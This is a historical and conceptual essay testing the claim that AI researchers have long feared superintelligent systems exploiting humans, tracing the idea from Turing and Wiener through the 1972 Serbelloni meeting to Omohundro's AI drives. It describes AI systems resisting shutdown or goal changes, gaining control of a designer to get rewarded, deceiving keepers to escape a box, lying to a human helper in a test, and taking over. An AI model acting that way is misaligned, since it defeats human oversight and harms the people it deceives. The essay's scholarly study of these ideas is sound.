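# Have AI researchers long worried that superintelligent systems would exploit humans? The claim and the literature cited for it

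## What the claim says and what would count as support

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all domains that matter. For decades, people have written that such a system might deceive, exploit or kill humans, or escape their control. Journalists and academics often summarize this writing in one background sentence, saying that AI researchers have long worried about superintelligent systems exploiting people or escaping their control. This is a claim about the history and opinions of a profession, and whether it is true doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

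Versions of the claim are easy to find. An Associated Press article by Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan, which ABC News ran as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), begins "For years, artificial intelligence researchers have warned" and goes on to mention engineered diseases, nuclear war and a planet turned into paper-clip factories. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) wrote that "many researchers and others have been warning about the existential threat", citing a *Nature* editorial, a newspaper article and a popular book.

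The Christian Science Monitor's *Test for humans* (2023) uses the phrase "AI researchers have long worried", but the old worries it lists are lost jobs, fake video and hackers who steal money and data. It describes AI taking over humanity as a new warning that only "some" researchers give.

### Five questions inside one sentence

Assessing the claim requires deciding who counts as an AI researcher, how long "long" is, and whether "worried" means thinking something possible, likely, or urgent. It also requires deciding which AI systems the claim covers and what counts as exploiting humans.

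In the narrow sense, an AI researcher is someone who does technical research on AI, but writers often use the phrase more broadly. The paper clip example in the Associated Press story comes from Nick Bostrom, whom the fuller text in Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026) correctly calls a philosopher. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* includes Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell among the "leading AI researchers" who joined Stephen Hawking in a 2014 warning. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, but Tegmark was a cosmologist at the time. Surveys have the same problem. One group of the "AI experts" whose forecasts appear in *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) consisted of participants in a 2011 conference called Philosophy and Theory of AI. They had probably thought harder about superintelligence than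 most engineers had, which makes them a poor sample of engineers. Even if a philosopher's view of AI is correct, it isn't evidence of what AI researchers thought.

As for "long", Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, traces the worry to the mathematicians Alan Turing, in 1951, and Norbert Wiener, less than a decade later. Those dates are early enough, but an early quotation doesn't show whether anyone took up the idea over the next forty years. Menezes also invokes Turing, yet the three sources cited for "have been warning" all date from 2013 to 2016. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) says nearly the opposite of the usual claim, describing loss of control as "long a classic trope of science fiction" that has only now become a concrete scientific problem.

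"Worried" can mean that a researcher thinks a catastrophe is possible, thinks it is probable, or considers it urgent, and a source that reports only one of these does not establish the other two. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%, as Veiga reported. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. These estimates differ in their conditions and time spans, but even people who give the same number can differ in how alarmed they are. Someone may also think a catastrophe fairly likely but a century away, or very unlikely but still urgent to prevent.

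The sources also differ on which machines they mean. Bostrom's definition, which Menezes quotes, covers any intellect far beyond the human level in "virtually all domains of interest", but Menezes applies it to a system with abilities only comparable to a human's. In the Associated Press text in Claims Journal, superintelligence is another name for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or surpasses people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. Surveys tend to use a third concept, high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Veiga connects the fear to events of July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Those models were not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. One person can fear all of these systems, but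 the evidence for each fear is separate.

### Exploitation and its neighbours

The word "exploiting" needs the most clarification, because philosophers use it in a fairly settled way that writers on AI mostly ignore. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study led from Google DeepMind, adopts the philosophers' definition of exploitation as taking unfair advantage of a person's circumstances. In the standard example, a traveller in a desert has plenty of water and charges a very high price for it to another who is dying of thirst. Both are better off after the sale, but it is still exploitation because the seller takes unfair advantage of the buyer's plight. A person can therefore be exploited without ending up worse off than before.

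They also give a software example, in which an online casino tracks how often and how erratically its customers bet, uses this to identify likely gambling addicts, and shows them a "free bet" whenever the cursor moves towards the exit.

Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of a person's circumstances or weaknesses *for one's own ends*. In the casino, the ends are the owner's and the software is a tool. In the claim about superintelligence, the exploiter is the AI system itself, and it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) clearly states this fear, describing AI-driven content "preying on human weaknesses" and turning human energy towards goals useful to the AI systems. Much of the literature people cite is instead about people using machines as tools. The passage from Wiener's 1950 book that appears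 in *The history of digital ethics* (2025) concerns people who use machines to increase their control over other people. Ortutay and Chan report that many AI researchers see the danger in people and nations turning AI on their adversaries.

The word "exploit" is also ambiguous. In computer security, to exploit a flaw is to make use of it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, seems to mean roughly that when he calls the human brain "a great place to exploit". Whether an AI system that did this would also take unfair advantage of people depends on what it did next.

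Manipulation is influencing people by bypassing or subverting their judgement. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, an AI fitness coach manipulates users by playing on their shame about their bodies to keep them hooked, and by keeping quiet about the risks of too much exercise. Manipulation is one means of exploitation, but each can occur without the other. The traveller in the desert is exploited without being manipulated, because the traveller understands the bargain perfectly. On some German motorways, road crews paint lines that get closer together before a hazard, so that drivers feel they are speeding up and brake. The lines bypass drivers' reasoning but take unfair advantage of nobody. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found no consensus definition of manipulation and could not rule out that systems learn to manipulate without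 their designers intending it. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, distinguish exploitation from coercion, deception, domination and unjustified paternalism, and complain that the AI ethics literature tends to treat all of these as matters of fairness and bias.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it to include both cases where AI systems actively undermine the controls and cases where people passively hand control over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction and deals mainly with the active kind. The passive kind could occur in a country that lets AI systems balance its power grid, if the engineers who know the manual procedures retire and after fifteen years nobody can switch back. People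 would then have lost control without anyone having exploited them. The AI need not have gained anything either, a point that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes in general terms. The casino is the reverse case, because it involves exploitation through a system that the owner could still switch off at any time.

A takeover goes further than loss of control, because AI systems come to hold decisive power over human affairs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), whose lead author is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, gives the example of an AI that acts to preserve itself and is useful to people but too weak to overpower them. It might make a deal with them that benefits both sides, but the deal would probably last only until the AI no longer needed it.

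Disempowerment is the permanent and severe loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future, with or without extinction. It can happen through a takeover. It can also happen gradually, with no identifiable moment of takeover, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence until people's votes and work no longer change anything and the loss can't be reversed. People may still be comfortable when this happens.

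A superintelligent system could cause human extinction without using people. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such systems might end human existence because their preferences conflict with it, or just because they do not care. An AI that turned the planet into paper clips, for example, would kill people because they were in the way, and would have no interest in their weaknesses.

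The usual sentence hides a conflict between exploitation and extinction, since an exploiter needs its victims alive and with something worth taking. Thompson (2025) builds an economic argument on this in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Thompson calls it "conventional wisdom" that a misaligned superintelligence will destroy humanity, then asks what such a system would have an incentive to do. If it has no rivals, people cannot flee from it, and it wants things that people produce, then seizing everything would lead people to produce less and leave less to seize the next year. A patient system would therefore take over and exploit people without wiping them out, taking a share of what they produce and leaving the rest, much as a long-lived autocrat taxes subjects instead of plundering them.

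In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, expressed fears of both exploitation and extinction. AP's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* quotes him: "It may keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running." He added that after that, it might not. Most sources express only one of these fears, and someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everybody presumably expects it to have no use for them, at least not for long.

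### What each kind of evidence can show

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. As evidence, it cites the signatures on a 2023 statement, a probability estimate from Bengio, the survey with the 38% figure, and remarks by Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

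People who signed the 2023 statement agreed that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of AI wiping out humanity, which the statement ranks with nuclear war and pandemics. The statement contains nothing about superintelligence, control or exploitation, so someone worried only about terrorists using a chatbot to design a virus could sign it in good conscience. Veiga reports more than 350 signers, who include technology executives as well as researchers. Nobody knows how many people read the statement and declined to sign it.

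In 2023, Bengio put the chance that things turn out catastrophically at 20%. He is clearly an AI researcher, but his estimate shows only what one researcher thought that year. Altman and Musk run AI companies, so their remarks are evidence about the heads of AI companies. Such remarks can also serve the companies' interests. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments help the leading labs recruit.

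The survey is the only one of these items that is evidence on whether "broad" is accurate. It measures how common a view was among the people who answered one question at one time. The 38% is a minority, but that does not refute the sentence, since a respondent who put the chance at 5% might well agree that the threat deserves attention. The question gave human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome and did not mention exploitation. The survey also dates from 2023, so it cannot show what the field believed in 1993.

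Showing that the worry is long-standing requires old texts. A text shows that its author had the thought by a certain date, but not how many researchers shared the worry. It may not even show that the author was worried, since people also invent frightening machines to make a point about logic, or for fun. A thin written record doesn't prove that researchers were unworried either, because they may have talked about their worries informally and published on other topics, such as search algorithms.

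Experimental results can't show that researchers have long worried about exploitation. The historian Yuval Noah Harari often tells how GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, hired a human online to solve it, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the human grew suspicious. Gabriel and colleagues use the same episode as an instance of manipulation. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter compares Harari's version with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, and calls his version "wildly misleading". Even if Harari had every detail right, what a machine did in a test could give researchers a reason to start worrying, but it would not be evidence that they already were. If the people who designed such a test explain in their introduction what they feared and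 since when, that explanation does support the claim.

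## What AI researchers wrote and discussed between 1950 and 2009

In two British radio talks in 1951, Alan Turing said that machines might one day outthink people. The term "artificial intelligence" did not come into use until the mid-1950s, but Turing can reasonably be counted as an AI researcher. Donald Michie (1973) reviewed twenty-five years of the field in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* and dated its beginning to a paper Turing wrote in 1947.

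The BBC broadcast the first talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", on 15 May. Turing said that a thinking machine might think better than people do, and that people would feel humbled as a species even if they kept it under control by cutting the power "at strategic moments". He said that pigs or rats could in theory overtake humanity too, but nobody worries about this because people have lived with these animals for so long without the animals getting much cleverer. He thought that if machines ever overtook humanity, they would do so within a thousand years, which he called remote but near enough to "give us anxiety".

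Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He argued that machines would soon surpass people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

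Scholars still disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called it "comic-strip stuff", while the philosopher Diane Proudfoot read it as "gentle mockery" with a serious edge. Turing was certainly teasing intellectuals when he predicted great opposition from those afraid for their jobs. He may have enjoyed the prospect as much as he dreaded it. He talked about humiliation and loss of control, but never suggested that the machines would want anything from people.

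### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He had been trying to alarm the public since the 1940s. In 1949 the *New York Times* asked him for an article on the coming machine age and rejected his first draft. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old fears of technology, quotes from the second draft, in which Wiener predicted factories almost without workers and an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". He also wrote that machines would do what people asked for, not what they should have asked for. The editor wanted to combine the two drafts, and Wiener declined.

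*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputes the reassuring saying that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. Wiener cited draughts programs that learned from past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, beat the people who had programmed them. *Science* published the article in May 1960, a little over four months after he gave a version of it as a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

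Programmers could in principle work out why such a machine did what it did, but they might not finish until long after the machine had acted. A driver who notices a wall too late will hit it even with good brakes. The danger Wiener described therefore requires only that a machine be faster than people, not cleverer. An off switch doesn't remove the danger, because somebody has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no information about where his limbs are.

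The other half of the argument is that a machine may pursue the goal it was given even when that differs from what people want. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In his military example, engineers would have to train a machine on war games because nobody can train it on real nuclear wars. If the scoring differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might achieve a winning score even as the country was destroyed.

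Wiener came closest to the language of exploitation when he compared machines to slaves, but in that comparison people exploit the machines. Owners want slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but he thought that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have ended up controlling their less intelligent Roman masters. He feared that machines could come to control people in the same way, which would be a loss of human control and, if it went far enough, a takeover.

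Arthur Samuel of IBM replied in *Science* that September. Samuel had written the best-known draughts program of the day, so Wiener was using work like his as evidence. In the longest extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, Samuel says that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

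Samuel's argument answers Wiener's concern about machines with a will of their own, but not his example of the bottle factory, which has no will and ruins its owner by doing what the owner specified. Samuel's own program also weakened his argument. Michie later wrote that its ability to outplay Samuel had helped to discredit the cruder versions of "you only get out what you put in".

Samuel never came to agree with Wiener. Two decades later, in comments he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) approved of a calmer paper Wiener had written in the early 1950s, but described the later Wiener as having an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought people who agreed with Wiener were blaming the computer for human failings.

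### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician, had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. In December 1958 he gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory, which IBM issued the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it is about nerve cells and the perceptron, an early neural network. On page 17, though, Good wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He expected that people would no longer need to work. The outcome might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

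The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch had already expressed part of this idea in 1952, without alarm. He wrote that a learning machine able to copy itself could also build machines better adapted to their surroundings. The forum post *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion* points to the passage.

Good was optimistic in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1962 essay for a popular collection of scientific speculation. He foresaw unemployment, and overpopulation once machines had eliminated disease, but expected the machines to suggest remedies. He wanted there eventually to be only one such "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, in case several came into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he thought the two would presumably meet by satellite and decide to merge, which he saw as a possible route to world government.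 He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity, which is close to what people now call superintelligence. Good wrote that it would be the last invention anyone need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But people could trust the machine's answer only if it was already docile, and Good didn't explain how to make it so.

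Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage usually leave out the condition and the paper's first sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. He feared doing without the machine more than he feared building it, though he mentioned that humanity might become redundant and was unsure whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. He put the size of that value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, or one "megakeynes". His opinion had shifted by 1998, when he wrote in a biographical note that he now suspected "survival" in that first sentence should read "extinction".

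In the 1965 paper, Good also found it curious that people made the point about control "so seldom outside of science fiction". As an example of what clever people missed, he cited B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good had spent years talking to computer scientists and thought hardly any of them had noticed the problem.

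### Fortune's tour of the field, and Minsky

Burck (1964) found much the same when reporting on the field in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*. Burck began with the ancient fear that human inventions will destroy their makers, then asked whether AI research justified it. Samuel scoffed at the idea of a machine with a will, and said that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, predicted programs that could do practically everything a human brain does, and were pleased about it. Marvin Minsky of MIT was pleased too, and spoke of an era that might be "dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines".

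The warnings in the article come from David Johnson of the University of Washington and Arthur Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, who had published a piece in *Science*. They feared that a computer's neat, unhesitating answers would tempt people to stop making value judgements, and that military systems would react too fast for the officers nominally in charge. Some computer people complained to Burck that the pair must think computer owners were "vastly stupid". Sixty years later, *Fortune* revived the article in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (Kahn, 2024). Kahn wrote that fears of mass unemployment, "or even the end of human civilization", had surrounded the scientists. In Burck's text, columnists and commentators fear for jobs and the human race in general fears destruction, while the scientists he interviewed mostly dismiss both fears.

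Minsky's views are harder to determine, partly because people quote him from an unreliable source. A 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach quotes him as hoping that computers, once in control, might "keep us as pets". *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) collects the complaints about that article. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal of the quotations in it, and another researcher said that many of them were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Turing "Ronald". The line about pets may be genuine, but it is poor evidence of what Minsky believed. Muehlhauser has better sources for Minsky's views in the 1960s. They show an optimist who said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime".

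In 1984 Minsky, then one of the most eminent AI researchers alive, wrote about the danger under his own name in the afterword to Vernor Vinge's science-fiction novella *True Names*. He argued that when people let a servant choose how to carry out their wishes, the risk of accidents grows with the range of means the servant has. The worst case would be a program designed to make itself ever more powerful, because a small design mistake could lead it to put its own goals ahead of people's. His argument combines Wiener's point about purposes with Good's intelligence explosion.

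### Villa Serbelloni, June 1972

Leading AI researchers met once before the 2000s to discuss threats from their own work. The Rockefeller Foundation hosted the meeting at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructed it from the foundation's archives and Michie's papers.

Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, spent almost two years arranging it. At first he called it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". In April 1971 he described its subject to the foundation as "possible threats to man", such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's intellectual self-image. By the time it opened on 11 June 1972, the title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research" and the agenda had grown to include benefits.

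Ten men took part. Five worked at universities: Michie, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse, and Cordell Green and John McCarthy of Stanford. (Powell lists McCarthy under MIT, but McCarthy was writing on Stanford letterhead that spring.) Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor came from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject. Michie wanted him as a "lay assessor".

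The participants were the core of the field. McCarthy had named it, and Bobrow had written a famous early program that solved algebra problems set in English. Michie had also invited Seymour Papert, Nils Nilsson and Bernard Meltzer, who could not come. Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, attended at his insistence, but the villa's director, William Olson, grouped her with the other wives as "non-conferees", and the written outline of the proceedings leaves her out. Olson thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

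Michie handed out the same questionnaire on the first day and the last. It asked when machines would match an adult human, whether intellectual life would flourish or atrophy, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". The group's fears survive in an unpublished outline by Green:

- People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines.
- People might lose control of systems too complex for them to understand.
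- Autonomous networks that ran cities might disregard human values.
- Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs".
- Democracies might become tyrannical with better tools for detection, persuasion and coercion.
- Countries might enter "cut-throat competition" in machine intelligence.

Half of these are fears about what people and governments would do with the machines. The others concern loss of control, mostly of the passive kind that Michie described in *Nature* the following February. Computer networks would come to run a city's electricity, traffic, police, banks and hospitals, step by step and for ordinary commercial reasons, until the residents depended on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. This scenario involves no exploitation, and the computers don't have to be very intelligent.

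The group proposed largely technical remedies: auditing procedures for computer programs, research into programs that could understand other programs, and lessons for the users of intelligent systems. Green also recorded an idea for state monitoring of access to large databases, as a safeguard against the megalomaniacs. The participants could not agree whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with computers into "mixed societies", so Green put that under neither heading. According to Powell, they largely refused to consider whether any of these worries should limit their research.

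At the end they signed a joint conclusion, which acknowledged "increasingly important social consequences" but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. McCarthy had called it "too early to speculate". Powell finds this disingenuous, since the group had just speculated for five days, and suggests that money and faith in their own research explain it. Money certainly mattered to Michie, who knew that the mathematician James Lighthill was about to recommend moving British funds away from research like his. A list of dangers would hardly have helped him. Powell's explanation has less support for the rest of the group. A person can list risks in good faith and still think it too early to act on them, and McCarthy had told Michie as much two months beforehand.

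After the Serbelloni meeting, Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour warned him that the others showed "rather little support". He planned a second meeting on the Greek island of Spetsai for 1974, then postponed it to 1975 and again to 1976, but never found enough money or participants. By then he was discussing the subject mainly with Balfour, the only man at Serbelloni who didn't work on AI, and was inviting historians and politicians instead of colleagues. He raised it again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh. The Serbelloni meeting was so little remembered that Margaret Boden, a historian of AI, wrote in a 2016 book that McCarthy had refused to go.

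### McCarthy and the reward button

In a letter to Michie dated 21 April 1972, McCarthy set out in eleven points the position he planned to argue at Serbelloni. He accepted nearly all of Good's argument. He thought computers could probably become more intelligent than people in every way, in five years or in five hundred. He expected that robots would not stay people's equals for long, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computer.

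McCarthy was still relaxed about it, and he ended by wondering whether the conference would be a waste of time. He thought robots that wanted freedom or power were unlikely, because programming those wants would take extra work, and it was easier and better to build machines that worked out how to reach a goal within constraints. He also thought policy on the use of advanced AI could wait until people understood it well enough to build it, when they could even ask the machine what the various policies would lead to.

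McCarthy's eighth point is the exception. He wrote that someone might build a system that improved itself without anyone understanding the improvements, and that this could be dangerous. If the designer rewarded the machine by pressing a button, and had programmed it to get the button pressed, the machine might find it easier to succeed by controlling the designer "than by catering to his whims". He added that such work was still too primitive to be dangerous.

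The sentence about the button comes closer to describing exploitation than anything in Turing, Wiener or Good. The machine needs something that only a person can give, and gets it by influencing that person. McCarthy also saw that a machine could do this without any lust for power, if it had a reward and an easier way to get it. But he wrote this in a private letter, and he expected the dangerous method to lose to his own approach, which was to understand intelligence first and then program it. Neural networks, which learn from data and are only partly understood by their makers, have since largely displaced that approach.

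A year later, McCarthy (1973) was more dismissive. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum on what the American military research agency ARPA should know about the field, he wrote that people could keep AI from "getting out of hand" if they wanted to. He argued that AI was in this respect less dangerous than nuclear or biological technology, because nobody would gain by building an uncontrollable machine, even in a war. He thought the main danger was that "the bad guys" would use AI successfully. In his view, little could or should be done yet, because methods of control had to wait for a better understanding of intelligence.

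The step about gain is the weak one. Nobody wants an uncontrollable machine, but that protects people only if builders can tell beforehand which machines they can control, and Wiener had argued in 1960 that they often can't.

### From Weizenbaum to Vinge

Muehlhauser found in histories of the field that, after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the medium term. Early forecasts had failed embarrassingly, and researchers had become cautious. Someone who doesn't expect a superintelligent machine has little reason to worry about one, or at least to write about that worry.

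Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT, was the field's best-known dissenter of the 1970s. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was shocked at how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he condemned his colleagues, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", for ignoring what their work did to people. He argued that computers should not do jobs that call for wisdom or compassion, even if they could. He also worried about programs so large that nobody understood them. His concern was what people would hand over to machines and how they would come to see themselves. He did not fear that a program would start taking advantage of people for purposes of its own, though ELIZA does show how easily a program could take advantage of lonely people.

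McCarthy and others attacked the book in reviews. Michie, who had circulated a paper of Weizenbaum's before Serbelloni, now wrote of "Weizenbaum's demagogy". Powell argues that the two sides shared more than either admitted, including the fear of incomprehensible programs, though historians have usually described the dispute as one dissenter against a united profession.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent robots would supplant humanity within about a century. He looked forward to this, and regarded the robots as humanity's descendants, much as parents expect their children to replace them. His example shows that a researcher could predict a takeover without being worried about it.

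Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, so he wasn't primarily an AI researcher. In March 1993 he told a symposium co-sponsored by NASA that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. This prospect, which he called the singularity, frightened him. He based the idea on Good's intelligence explosion.

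Vinge doubted that anyone could lock such a machine up. He asked his audience to imagine being prisoners in their own houses, with captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over a few years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. Vinge thought extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome, and suggested thinking about how people treat animals. His published text finally combines nearly all of the modern worry, in which a superintelligence deceives its keepers, escapes, and may then have uses for minds like ours.

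### The presidential panel of 2008 and 2009

Talk of the singularity spread through the 1990s and 2000s, mostly outside university AI departments. By 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro had all published theoretical papers on the danger of advanced AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading American society, decided to ask researchers what they thought of it.

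He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired a panel of about two dozen people, nearly all prominent in academic or industrial AI. Members included Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Boden. One subgroup considered long-term questions about the pace and control of AI, another considered nearer-term disruption, and a third considered ethics and law. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The location recalled the 1975 meeting there at which biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

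The chairs published an interim report that August. The members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and a large-scale loss of human control over AI systems. Some wanted research to define an "intelligence explosion" properly in order to judge its likelihood. Members broadly supported more work on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unpleasant surprises. The panel also suggested explaining to the public why scientists felt comfortable. Members considered nearer dangers, such as criminals using AI, more pressing.

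The *New York Times* had reported on the panel in July, under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The panel is among the best evidence against the usual claim for that date, though a reader who saw only the headline would take the panel as evidence for it. Horvitz picked the members, so they were not a random sample of the profession, but they were a much larger and more varied group than the ten men at Serbelloni.

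### How widely researchers shared the worry

The people who did most of the worrying were not typical. Wiener was a mathematician who never belonged to the group that took the name AI, Good was a statistician, and Vinge was better known for his novels. The people who built the early programs were mostly calm. Samuel ridiculed the fear, Simon and Newell looked forward to machines that could do everything, and McCarthy thought the problem real but easy to postpone. Turing and Michie are the clearest exceptions, along with Minsky in 1984. That makes three very eminent exceptions, and three people can't show what a profession thought. (Opinion below that level may have been less settled. When Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, only about half of those who answered called the risk of a takeover negligible.)

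Several of these discussions took place outside the field's own journals and conferences. Turing spoke on the radio, and Wiener, Samuel, Johnson and Kobler argued in *Science*. Michie covered Serbelloni in a few paragraphs at the end of an article about robots and chess in *Nature*, a general science journal. The field's own international conference took up social effects in 1973 with a survey paper on forecasting that expressed a "strong mood of optimism".

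In 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni presented *The First Law of Robotics: A Call to Arms*, a rare treatment of harm at a major AI conference. They took the title from Isaac Asimov's stories and asked how to stop a software agent from doing damage while following orders. In one example, a user tells an agent to free some disk space, and it deletes files that nobody can replace. The example illustrates the same problem as Wiener's bottle factory. Weld and Etzioni proposed technical solutions, but they were considering software that was far from superintelligent.

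The standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, closed its first edition in 1995 with a short section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" The second edition, in 2003, listed risks from AI that included the loss of jobs, leisure, uniqueness, privacy and accountability, and the end of the human race.

There was some continuity between these people, mostly through personal ties. Turing, Good and Michie were friends from Bletchley Park. Michie gave Good's paper to the Serbelloni group, Minsky wrote the afterword for Vinge, and Vinge took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good. But nobody founded a journal, a research programme or a regular meeting on the subject, and Michie, who tried hardest, could not get his colleagues to return for a second conference. Newcomers therefore tended to start again from fiction, as Turing and Wiener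 did with Butler. Even Michie left Wiener's article off his reading list for Serbelloni, though *Science* had printed it only twelve years earlier.

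## Theoretical papers on why a capable system might take advantage of people

Wiener, Good and McCarthy each gave the danger a few paragraphs at most. From 2007, a small number of writers turned remarks like theirs into arguments with stated premises, which made the reasoning easier to criticize. Most of these arguments are about why a capable AI system would resist shutdown and collect resources. Few writers asked what such a system might gain from people, and those who asked most directly were an economist, a law professor and a philosopher.

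### From almost any goal to resources and survival

Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois who had done research on machine learning, was an AI researcher in the narrow sense. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. By "drives" he meant tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version he gave in March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, lays out the steps of the argument.

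By his definition, an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is. Suppose the goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. A robot with this goal can't win games if somebody unplugs it, so stopping that person serves the goal. More computing power and money would help it win, and the goal gives it no reason not to break into computers or rob banks to get them. If somebody tried to make the robot play draughts as well, it would play less chess, so resisting the change also serves its current goal. The robot doesn't need to feel fear or ambition to do any of this. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. This idea came to be called instrumental convergence.

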